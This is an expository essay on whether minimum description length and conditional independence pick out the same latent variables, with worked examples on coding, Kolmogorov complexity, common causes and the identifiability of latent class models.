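# Do Description Length and Conditional Independence Pick Out the Same Latent Concepts?

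## What is a latent concept, and when do two criteria agree on one?

A latent variable is a quantity that we don't observe directly but include in a model to explain quantities we do observe. The classic example is general intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Other examples are the disease behind a set of symptoms and the topic behind the words of a text. We write the observed quantities, or observables, as $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the latent variable, or latent, as $\Lambda$. A latent concept is a latent that groups cases so that we can infer something about a case from its group.

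Anyone can posit any variable, so we need a way to tell good latents from bad ones. Researchers in one tradition judge a latent by how much it shortens a description of the data. Those in another judge it by whether the observables become independent of one another once the latent is known. Bayesian model selection, which compares models by the probability they gave to the data, is a third test, usually grouped with the first.

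An identity connects the first two criteria. Suppose a sender writes down the latent and then each observable separately, using the latent as context. The message is longer than necessary by the dependence among the observables that the latent fails to explain, plus the uncertainty about the latent that remains once all the observables are known. A latent satisfies both criteria when both amounts are zero. Much of the trouble comes from latents for which one amount is small and the other is large.

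### An illness behind symptoms

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have influenza. Among those who have it, 80% have a fever and 80% have a cough. Among the others, 20% have a fever and 20% have a cough. Within each group, fever and cough occur independently. Across the whole clinic, half the patients have a cough, but 68% of those with a fever do, so a fever is evidence of a cough. If a doctor already knows that a patient has influenza, the chance of a cough is 80% whether or not the patient has a fever, so the illness accounts for the entire correlation between the symptoms.

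*Psychiatric comorbidity* describes the standard approach in psychometrics (the statistics of psychological measurement), which treats a disorder as a latent that explains the correlations among symptoms and assumes that the symptoms do not act on one another. Critics think this is wrong for depression, because insomnia may cause fatigue, which may then trigger loss of interest. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* sets out this objection. If the critics are right, symptoms will still be correlated among depressed patients with the same underlying condition. Independence given the latent is therefore a claim about the observables that can be false.

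There is also an older dispute about whether latents are real. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) frames it as whether a variable such as extraversion refers to a property that people have independently of the researcher's model. The latent can be read as a common cause of the test answers, or as a "behavior domain", roughly the score a person would get on an infinite set of relevant items. The criteria below apply either way, since they depend only on a latent's statistical relation to the observables.

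Some researchers define a latent variable as one that makes the observed variables conditionally independent. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, lists this as one of three established kinds of definition before offering his own alternative. Researchers also test for conditional independence in data. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) tests whether one spatial ability could account for four scores on spatial tasks, and applies the same test to four survey questions about dishonest behavior.

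### Bits, codes and dependence

All the comparisons are in bits, a unit that comes from codes. Take a system with four states of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Entropy, and Short Codes* (2008) gives the states the codewords 1, 01, 001 and 000. The average message is then 1.75 bits long, compared with 2 bits if all the codewords had the same length.

Why not shorten the last codeword from 000 to 10? Because a receiver who gets 1001 could then read it as the fourth state followed by the second, or as the first followed by the third. Short codewords are scarce. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a codeword of length $\ell$ uses up a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all possible binary strings, and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. The cheapest way to spend this budget is to give each outcome a fraction equal to its probability $p$. Setting $2^{-\ell} =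 p$ gives a length of

$$\ell = -\log_2 p \text{ bits.}$$

An outcome with probability 1/8 therefore gets 3 bits. For most probabilities the formula gives a fractional length, which no single codeword can have. But as Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025), Shannon proved that no code can beat the formula on average, and arithmetic coding, which can encode a long run of outcomes as one message, gets extremely close to it. From here on, "code length" means $-\log_2 p$, fractions included.

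**Entropy** is the expected code length under the best code:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x).$$

For the four-state system it is 1.75 bits.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is the price of using the wrong code. If outcomes follow $P$ and the sender has built a code for $Q$, the extra cost per outcome is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A sender who mistakenly thinks the four states are equally likely uses 2 bits instead of 1.75, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

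The remaining definitions concern several variables at once. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), a variable $X$ has eight equally likely states, a variable $Y$ has four, and the two are always both odd or both even. Their individual entropies are 3 and 2 bits, but only 16 joint states are possible, all equally likely, so the joint entropy $H(X,Y)$ is 4 bits.

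**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty left in one variable, on average, after someone learns the other:

$$H(X \mid Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y).$$

Here that is 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

**Mutual information** is the amount that each variable reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

Here that is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit, the bit that says "odd" or "even".

**Total correlation** extends mutual information to any number of variables:

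$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

Three fair coins glued together so that they always land alike have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Total correlation is also the divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that would hold if the variables were independent, so it equals the number of extra bits a sender uses by encoding each variable separately.

**Conditional independence** means that the joint distribution splits into separate factors once the latent is fixed:

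$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda).$$

Equivalently, the total correlation given the latent, $\sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda)$, is zero. In the odd-and-even example, if the latent is the parity, then given the latent $X$ has 2 bits of entropy, $Y$ has 1 bit and the pair has 3 bits, so the total correlation is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. A latent that meets this condition mediates between the observables, or screens them off from one another. When the condition holds only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, measure the error by the divergence between the true distribution and its factored version, which equals the total correlation given the latent.

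### Two examples to carry forward

In the topic example, a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens (units of text, here whole words) is then drawn independently and with equal chances from that topic's two words, which are cat and dog for animals and hammer and saw for tools. A single token has four equally likely values, or 2 bits. Because the tokens share a topic, a pair has only eight equally likely values, or 3 bits, and all three have sixteen, or 4 bits. Encoding the three tokens separately would take 6 bits, so the total correlation is 6 − 4 = 2 bits.

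In the noisy copies example, $Z$ is a fair bit, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies of it, each wrong with probability 0.1 independently of the other. The copies agree 82% of the time, either because both are right (0.81) or both are wrong (0.01). Each copy has an entropy of 1 bit, the pair has a joint entropy of 1.680 bits, and the mutual information between the copies is 0.320 bits.

| Quantity, in bits | Topic example | Noisy copies |
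|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one observable | 2 | 1 |
| Joint entropy of all observables | 4 | 1.680 |
| Total correlation | 2 | 0.320 |
| Total correlation given the latent | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the latent | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of the latent given one observable | 0 | 0.469 |
| Entropy of the latent given all observables | 0 | 0.258 |

Both latents mediate perfectly, but they differ in the last two rows. Any one token is enough to identify the topic, but even both copies together leave some doubt about $Z$, mostly because they disagree in 18% of cases, and then $Z$ could be either value.

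### What "the same concept" could mean

Whether two criteria pick out the same concept depends on what counts as the same. There are at least four possible definitions, and even in the topic example, two criteria can meet one without meeting another.

Suppose one learner, Ann, posits the topic as her latent, and another, Ben, posits the first token. Ben's latent mediates just as well as Ann's, because anyone who knows the first token knows the topic, and the other tokens then reveal nothing more about each other. Ann and Ben have the same number of latents and draw the same graph, with an arrow from one latent node to each of the three tokens. Yet they do not have the same concept in any useful sense. Ben's latent carries 2 bits and Ann's carries 1. The first token determines the topic, but the topic leaves open whether the first token was cat or dog.

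A stricter standard requires each latent to be a function of the other, so that $H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') = H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = 0$. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents isomorphic, and in the approximate case they require only that both entropies be small. Renaming "animals" and "tools" as 0 and 1 passes this test, as it should. So does replacing one four-way variable with a pair of yes-or-no variables that together carry the same information. Two criteria can therefore agree while finding different numbers of latents, and finding the same number doesn't guarantee that they agree.

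The graph separately specifies which tokens depend on the variable. A third learner could have exactly Ann's topic variable but connect it only to the second and third tokens. Its graph would be wrong, because the first token also depends on the topic.

The last sense concerns whether everyone who applies a given criterion to the same observables would arrive at the same latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider a version of this question in which two agents make identical predictions about the observables but may use entirely different latents. They ask when the first agent can guarantee that her latent is a function of the second agent's, whichever mediating latent he chose. This condition is weaker than isomorphism because it requires a function in only one direction. Ann has the guarantee and Ben does not, although both their latents mediate, so conditional independence alone is too weak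 to make learners converge.

### Three marks of a good concept

By the description-length criterion, a latent is good if the total message is short when the sender states the latent and then the observables given the latent. (Full versions, known as two-part codes, also count the length of the model's description.) The intuition is that a concept should save words. Yudkowsky gives an example where two properties, with probabilities 3/8 and 1/4, occur together with probability 8/64, compared with 6/64 if they were independent. Naming the properties separately takes about 3.42 bits, while a single word for the combination takes 3. He points out that such a word saves length exactly when seeing one property is evidence for the other. If green eyes and black hair occurred together no more often than expected by chance, and predicted nothing else, a word for people with both would neither help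 with inference nor shorten messages.

A concept can seem to shorten a description of the data if the length of its own definition isn't counted. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky describes days by four attributes, such as sky and wind, which gives 24 possible kinds of day. There are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, ways to sort those into members and non-members of a concept, and many of them have no description shorter than a list. A boundary drawn around exactly the cases already seen fits them perfectly but predicts nothing. He therefore proposes requiring simple boundaries around dense clusters. Commenters replied that people also coin words for things they care about, so somebody fond of red flowers may want a word for them whatever the statistics. That seems right about words, but the criteria compared here don't assess whether a concept matches what people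 care about.

Under the conditional-independence criterion, a latent is better the closer the observables are to being independent given it. The common cause principle in philosophy is a related idea about causation. The criterion is appealing because such latents simplify reasoning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, lists five traits: speaking a language, having ten digits, wearing clothes, being vulnerable to hemlock and having red blood. Each is evidence about every other, which makes ten pairs to keep track of. If the traits are independent given "human", a reasoner can use the visible ones to judge whether something is human, then predict the rest from that judgment alone. He concedes that such independence is usually only approximate.

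These posts treat shortening the message and screening off the observables as two aspects of the same property. Their argument shows that a joint code can beat separate codes exactly when the observables depend on one another, so there is something for a latent to explain. It doesn't show that the latent with the shortest message is the one that makes the observables conditionally independent. In the noisy copies example, $Z$ screens off the observables perfectly, but a sender who includes $Z$ uses part of the message for a fact that the receiver could never fully recover from the data.

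Bayesian model selection prefers the model with the highest marginal likelihood, the probability it gives the data after averaging over its parameters and its latents. A model flexible enough to fit almost any data has to spread its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives little to the one observed. This criterion is usually grouped with description length because minus the logarithm of a probability is a code length. But the code describes only the observables, not the latent. On average, a model of the noisy copies that contains $Z$ needs 1.680 bits per pair, and so does a table of the four joint probabilities, if each has the right parameter values. Any preference between them therefore has to come from their priors over those values.

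## How does minimum description length judge a latent variable?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the explanation of a dataset that leads to the shortest description of the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, ten years after Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a closely related method, minimum message length. Neither method gives latents special status. A latent belongs in a description if leaving it out would make the description longer.

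### The two-part code

In Rissanen's original version, a sender describes a model $M$, then describes the data $D$ with the model's help. The best model is the one that minimizes the total

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) illustrates the trade-off by fitting curves to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but the sender then has to list large errors. With $n$ points, a polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass through all of them, but the sender has to describe its $n$ coefficients. The shortest total usually comes from a curve in between, which also tends to predict new points better.

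The data part has length $-\log_2 P(D \mid M)$, by the code-length formula above. The length of the model part is harder to determine, because there are many ways to encode a model. The sender and receiver must agree on a code before they see the data. Otherwise they could agree to encode whatever they observed as "1", and every dataset would look perfectly regular.

They also have to decide how precisely to state the parameters. In $n$ coin flips the number of heads lies between 0 and $n$, so stating the frequency exactly takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. That turns out to be too precise. Chance alone moves a frequency by something like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the sender loses little by rounding to steps of that size. There are about $\sqrt{n}$ such steps between 0 and 1, which makes the price of one parameter $\log_2 \sqrt{n}$, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. For a model with $k$ parameters, the total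 is about

$$-\log_2 P(D \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n,$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the best-fitting parameter values. There is also a constant that does not depend on $n$. The price of the parameters grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, while the saving from a better fit grows in proportion to it. So a latent that saves any fixed amount per case will eventually repay its cost.

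### How many samples does the topic variable need?

In the topic example, a sender who states the topic first uses 1 bit for the topic and 1 bit for each token, or 4 bits per triple. This saves 2 bits per triple compared with coding the tokens separately. But the sender also has to explain once what the topics are, and the length of that explanation depends on how much the receiver already knows.

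Suppose the receiver knows that there are two equally likely topics and that the words within a topic are equally likely, but doesn't know which words belong to which topic. There are 16 ways to assign four words to two topics, so the sender needs 4 bits to specify the assignment. Using the topics saves those 4 bits back over the first two triples, and from the third triple on, the whole message is shorter than it would be without them.

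Now suppose the receiver knows none of the probabilities. To code the tokens separately, the sender must transmit three probabilities per token (the fourth follows, since they add up to 1), or nine altogether. The topic model requires one probability for the topic and three for each token under each topic, or nineteen. It shortens the total message only if it saves more bits in coding the data than the ten extra parameters take to send.

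| What the sender has to describe | Extra cost of the topic model, in bits | Triples needed for a net saving |
|---|---|---|
| The word lists only | 4 | 3 |
| All probabilities, in steps of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $5 \log_2 n$ | about 8 |
| All probabilities, in steps of about $1/n$ | $10 \log_2 (n+1)$ | about 23 |

These figures assume that the frequencies in the sample match the true probabilities. The figure of 8 is also rough because its formula omits the constant, which matters in such a small sample.

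The latent in the noisy copies example is much less useful. Stating $Z$ takes 1 bit and each copy then takes 0.469, for a total of 1.938 bits. That is only 0.062 bits less than coding the two copies separately, because most of the saving is used up encoding the part of $Z$ that the copies don't reveal. The three extra parameters take $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits each, so including $Z$ doesn't shorten the total description until there are about 180 pairs.

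The same accounting determines how finely to record a latent's values. Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, applies it to the temperature of a physical system. Recording another bit of the temperature is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the system's exact state by more than a bit. If the best number of bits is zero, on Mahon's view temperature is not an inherent feature of that system, even if someone can measure it. He compares this to describing a white horse as having white stripes on a white background, which isn't exactly false but lengthens the description for no benefit.

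### Codes that leave the parameters out

Two-part codes waste some of their codewords. Suppose a sender wants to transmit two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The best-fitting probability of heads must be 0, 1/2 or 1, and naming one of these takes $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Two tails then take 1.58 bits in total, because a probability of 0 already determines both flips. But the code also contains a longer codeword for two tails, which names the probability 1/2 and uses 2 more bits for the flips. The sender never needs this longer codeword, and without it other codewords could be shorter.

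Rissanen's later work, which Grünwald calls "refined" MDL, replaces the two parts with a single code for the data. Its central example is **normalized maximum likelihood** (NML). NML starts with the highest probability that any parameter value gives each possible dataset. For the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11, these are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1. Grünwald and Roos (2019) calculate in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that they add up to 5/2, so they can't be the probabilities used for a code. NML divides each by 5/2 to make them add up to 1. The sequence 00 then has probability 0.4 and takes 1.32 bits to encode.

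Under NML, every sequence takes exactly $\log_2(5/2) = 1.32$ bits more to encode than it would with the parameter value that fits it best. No other code has a smaller worst-case overhead. This overhead, the model's complexity, is roughly the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that we can distinguish with a sample of that size. Models with equally many parameters can differ in complexity. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws relating physical intensity to perceived intensity, each with two parameters. They generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, and Stevens's more flexible law fitted better in 67% of them.

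**Prequential coding** (short for "predictive sequential") is another way to avoid transmitting the parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same model and use it to predict the next observation. The sender encodes that observation in $-\log_2$ of its predicted probability bits, and both then update the model in the same way. One good rule for coins sets the probability of heads to the number of heads so far plus 1/2, divided by the number of flips so far plus 1. The first flip takes 1 bit. If it is tails, a second tails has probability 3/4 and takes 0.42 bits. If the predictor used past frequencies without the extra 1/2, heads would have a predicted probability of zero after two tails, and encoding it would take infinitely many bits.

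| Code length in bits | 00 or 11 | 01 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best parameter value, chosen in hindsight | 0 | 2 |
| Two-part code | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| NML | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Prequential code | 1.42 | 3.00 |

Prequential coding is convenient for neural networks because it doesn't require a code for the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the number of bits the trained network would need for its training labels from the prequential total. They use the difference as a measure of how much the network has learned, and its correlation with generalization error was above 0.9 in image-classification experiments. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the number of bits the trained network would need for new examples. Their measure is close to zero for random labels,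 because training on them doesn't make new labels easier to predict.

A single-part code can favor a model with two topics over a model with none, but it doesn't assign a topic to any particular triple. In the topic example, a prequential learner that has seen plenty of text uses 2 bits for the first token of a triple, which reveals the topic, and 1 bit for each of the others. The total is still 4 bits, but the message no longer contains a topic. The marginal likelihood corresponds to another single-part code. Grünwald and Roos report that NML is often hard to compute for models with latents, so many applications still use two-part codes.

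### The shortest program

All of these codes depend on a family of models chosen in advance. **Kolmogorov complexity** removes that restriction by allowing any computer program. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits.

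No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Practical MDL therefore uses more limited languages, such as polynomials or topic models, in which people can compute the shortest description, but it misses any regularity the language can't express.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett used the same idea to define when a pattern exists. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. One of his examples is an image of black and white bars with varying amounts of noise. If noise has flipped 10% of the dots in a 900-dot frame, the bars take a few words to describe and the flipped dots take about 422 bits, while listing every dot takes 900 bits. The bars are therefore real by this test. If noise flips half the dots, listing the flips takes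 as many bits as listing the dots, so there is no longer a pattern.

By Dennett's standard, the topic in our example is real. But his test doesn't pick out a single best pattern. He accepted that two observers could see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and both could be right.

### Scrambled latents

A short total length doesn't guarantee that the parts of the description make sense. Suppose the documents in a collection vary in topic, language, tense and formality, and that these properties are independent, each with two equally likely values. A sender can describe each document with one bit per property, followed by the words. If the sender replaces each bit with the parity of the other three (1 if an odd number of them are 1, otherwise 0), each document still takes four bits. Applying the same rule again restores the original bits, so the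 decoder needs only one more line of code. Yet no new bit by itself carries information about any one of the four properties.

More generally, if a program of $c$ bits can undo a scrambling of the latents, then the scrambled description is at most about $c$ bits longer than the original, which is negligible for a large dataset. A strict minimizer would still prefer the original if it were even one bit shorter, but the most readable version isn't guaranteed to be the shortest. Demski suggests in *Condensation* that many people imagine the shortest program for some data as a beautiful scientific theory, when it could be "an incomprehensible mess". The same difficulty arises with Wentworth and Lorell's two agents, who make the same predictions but may use unrelated latents. We can't learn anything about the variables inside an agent's program from its length and predictions alone.

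One reply is that algorithmic information theory can divide a description into meaningful parts. We can describe a string $x$ by describing a set $S$ that contains it and then saying which member of $S$ it is, which takes $K(S) + \log_2 |S|$ bits. The **Kolmogorov structure function** gives the smallest achievable $\log_2 |S|$ for each limit on $K(S)$. If this two-part description takes about $K(x)$ bits, $S$ is an **algorithmic sufficient statistic**, and the simplest such set is the minimal one.

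Suppose the string $x$, in which 0s are four times as common as 1s, has exactly 2,000 1s. The set of all 10,000-bit strings with 2,000 1s takes few bits to describe, and picking out one member takes about 7,213 bits. This set is a good candidate for the minimal statistic. The set of all 10,000-bit strings is even simpler, but using it raises the total to 10,000 bits. The set containing only $x$ also gives a short total, but its description includes all the noise. The minimal statistic therefore contains the regularity and leaves the noise to the index that picks out $x$ from the set. *Algorithmic information theory*, a 2008 survey, relates this to learning, understood as a search for the regular properties of data.

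This separates structure from noise, but it doesn't distinguish between concepts. A sufficient statistic depends on which sequences are in the set of likely documents, not on how anyone describes the set. The original and scrambled labels define the same set, so they lead to the same statistic. The same is true of the topic and the first token, which Ann and Ben used as their latents.

Another reply is to restrict the form of the description. Mahon warns that many kinds of model give very short descriptions to some data that look random to people. He therefore requires the structured part to be a tree in which small, neighboring pieces combine into larger ones, as letters form words. This may well produce more readable descriptions, but the readability comes from the tree requirement, which is an additional assumption about what people find meaningful.

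### The choice of coding language

The other main objection is that description length depends on the language. The standard answer is the **invariance theorem**, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that for every string $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. Any program in $B$ becomes a program in $A$ if we put the interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$. The same argument works with $A$ and $B$ swapped.

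The constant can be large compared with the data. Suppose translation can add up to 1,000 bits (only 125 bytes) in either direction. Changing the language could then shift a comparison between two models by up to 2,000 bits, and the topic variable would need 1,000 triples to offset that. There is also no upper limit on $c$ across all languages, since anyone can design a general-purpose language in which a chosen string has a one-bit program. The theorem also concerns only lengths, so the shortest programs in two languages could be almost equally long and still contain completely different latents.

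Grünwald replies that MDL doesn't allow just any code. NML specifies one for each model, and the resulting complexity doesn't change when the parameters are rewritten in other units. Even with a two-part code, any fixed way of encoding the models will lead to the true model given enough data, if the true model is among the candidates. But Grünwald and Roos describe cases where every candidate is wrong and MDL keeps choosing a worse one over the best available, however much data there is.

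Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the classic philosophical version of the problem. Call an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But if we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before that time, otherwise green), then the definition of "green" has to mention a time.

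In Goodman's case, more data won't help before the specified time, because both hypotheses fit every observation equally well. The invariance theorem makes the difference between languages small relative to the total description length, but when two models fit equally well, even a small difference decides between them. NML can't break the tie either, because each hypothesis makes a single definite prediction and so has a complexity of zero. The tie ends when somebody examines a new emerald after the specified time. But the scrambled labels make the same predictions as the original ones for every possible document, so any preference between them always comes from $L(M)$, and therefore from the language.

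## How does conditional independence judge a latent variable?

A latent passes the conditional-independence criterion if $P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$. Whether this holds depends only on the joint distribution of the latent and the observables, not on a choice of coding language. The condition is too easy to satisfy, because for any given data many latents pass, some of them useless. Most of the theory is about what conditions to add so that fewer pass.

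### Common causes, latent classes and graphs

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He held that if two events occur together more often than chance would explain, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause that makes each more likely and screens them off from each other.

His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a version with numbers, in which the food is bad on 10% of nights. Given the quality of the food, the actors fall ill independently, each with probability 0.8 on bad nights and 0.1 on other nights. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses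 were unrelated. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is only 88%, so the cause isn't fully recoverable from its effects, as with $Z$ in the noisy copies example.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld built a statistical method on the same condition, which he called local independence. In an example he published with Neil Henry in 1968, 1,000 people say whether they read two journals, A and B. Of those who read A, 52% also read B, compared with 28% of the others. But among the more educated, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the less educated, 20% do. Education therefore accounts for the whole association. If nobody had recorded education, an analyst could still posit two hidden groups, as in a latent class model, and try to estimate their sizes and reading habits from the answers.

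Judea Pearl and other computer scientists later made conditional independence part of a general theory of graphs. Each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from its direct causes, called its parents. The joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. If the only arrows run from a single latent to every observable, the product is $P(\lambda)\prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$, which is Lazarsfeld's model. Other graphs can include arrows between observables, such as one from insomnia to fatigue.

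Graphs also show that screening off isn't the same as causing. $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$ if $Y$ causes both, but also if $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, or if that chain is reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that some variables screen off without being common causes, and some common causes don't screen off. Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory illustrates the second case. It runs a process that makes a chemical 80% of the time, at random, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. When the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant appear together 80% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has ever found such a factory.

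### A copy of the data always works

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, showed that a set of yes-or-no variables has a latent that screens them off from one another exactly when the variables have a joint distribution. In their proof, they construct a latent that takes a different value for each of the $2^n$ possible combinations of answers to $n$ variables. Once we fix the latent's value, every observable is a constant, and constants are trivially independent.

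For the noisy copies, this latent has the four values 00, 01, 10 and 11. It passes the test as well as $Z$ does, but it only relabels the data. Nobody can use it to predict one copy from the other, because finding its value requires seeing both. Suppes and Zanotti call the construction "artificial" and say this severely limits its scientific interest.

The requirement of a joint distribution rules out some sets of correlations, but only in unusual settings. For example, three variables that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability can't all have pairwise correlations of −1/2. The sum of their values is always odd, so its square is at least 1, which means the three correlations must add up to at least −1. Here they would add up to −3/2. Physicists meet this kind of obstacle in quantum experiments, where they can't measure all the variables at once. In a dataset that records every observable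 for every case, the frequencies form a joint distribution, so some latent always passes.

A latent can screen off two variables from each other without being a copy of either. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.64, Suppes and Zanotti's formula gives a latent that has a correlation of 0.8 with each and screens them off. Any other normally distributed latent whose correlations with the two variables multiply to 0.64 also screens them off. If those correlations are 1 and 0.64, the latent is a copy of one of the variables.

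The criterion becomes testable when we restrict how the latent may act. *Causality and Symmetry* gives a simple case with two interchangeable variables, each +1 or −1. If the latent must always give both the same expected value, then a latent that screens them off exists only when their correlation is zero or positive, because their covariance then equals the variance of that shared expected value, which can't be negative. A negative correlation would therefore refute any theory that posits such a latent.

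### Why three views are usually enough

The most common restriction is on the number of values, or classes, that the latent can have. A copy of ten yes-or-no answers may need 1,024 classes, so a model with three classes can fail. If it fits, the next question is whether it is **identifiable**, meaning that no other parameter values would give the observables the same distribution. (Swapping the names of the classes doesn't count as a difference.)

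A first check is to compare the number of parameters in the model with the number of independent probabilities in the data, which is $2^p - 1$ for $p$ yes-or-no observables. With $r$ classes, the model has $r-1$ parameters for the class sizes and $rp$ for the answers within the classes.

| Classes | Yes-or-no observables | Parameters | Probabilities from the data | Usually identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
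| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 15 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 31 | Yes |

Lazarsfeld and Henry's two journals are therefore too few to recover the education groups from the answers alone.

The noisy copies have the same problem, even if the analyst already knows that $Z$ is a fair bit and that each copy is equally likely to be wrong whichever value $Z$ has. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates, and write $c_i = 1 - 2e_i$. The copies agree with probability $(1 + c_1c_2)/2$, so if they agree in 82% of cases, the analyst learns only that $c_1c_2 = 0.64$. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.1 fit, but so do 0.05 and 0.144, or 0 and 0.18, in which case the latent is the first copy.

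A third copy solves this. The three rates of agreement reveal $c_1c_2$, $c_1c_3$ and $c_2c_3$, and

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}.$$

If all three products are 0.64, then $c_1$ is 0.8 and the first copy's error rate is 0.1. (The solution $c_1 = -0.8$ just swaps the names of the two values of $Z$.)

Joseph Kruskal proved a general version in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, built on it. For each of three observables, make a table with one row per class, listing the probabilities of the observable's values in that class. The table's Kruskal rank $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

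$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the distribution of the observables determines all the parameters, up to relabeling. For two classes the ranks have to add up to 6. An observable contributes 2 if its distribution differs between the classes and only 1 if it doesn't, so all three have to depend on the latent.

In the topic example, the ranks reach the required total, so Ann's topic model is the only two-class model that gives the tokens this distribution. Ben's latent, the first token, has four classes, which raises the required total to 10. His ranks add up to only 6. The table for the first token has rank 4, but the tables for the other two tokens each have rank 1 because "cat" and "dog" give identical rows in them.

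The limit of two classes excludes Ben's latent here. Kruskal's theorem assumes the number of classes is known, and Allman and colleagues set aside the problem of finding it. An analyst could choose the smallest number that fits, which would favor Ann's latent, but that preference for simplicity doesn't come from conditional independence.

With more than three observables, Allman and colleagues sort them into three groups and treat each group as a single observable. If the observables are yes-or-no and the latent has $r$ classes, $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ observables are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 5 for four classes and 21 for a thousand. The same method works for a latent that changes over time, as in a hidden Markov model, because the past, present and future observations are independent given the present state.

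These guarantees are generic, meaning they can fail for a set of parameter values with zero volume. For instance, if two classes give identical answer probabilities, the data determine only their combined size. Having fewer parameters than observable probabilities does not guarantee that the data determine the parameters either. Leo Goodman found that a model with three classes and four yes-or-no observables has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 probabilities available, but the distributions it produces fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit equally well.

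### When the latents are independent of one another

A model with several latents can include two different independence assumptions. One is that the observables are independent given all the latents, which is the criterion above. The other is that the latents are independent of one another:

$$P(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k) = \prod_j P(\lambda_j).$$

Neither condition implies the other. If we use the three tokens in the topic example as three latents, they screen off the observables, but they depend on one another because they share a topic. Two coin flips unrelated to the tokens are independent of each other but don't screen off the tokens.

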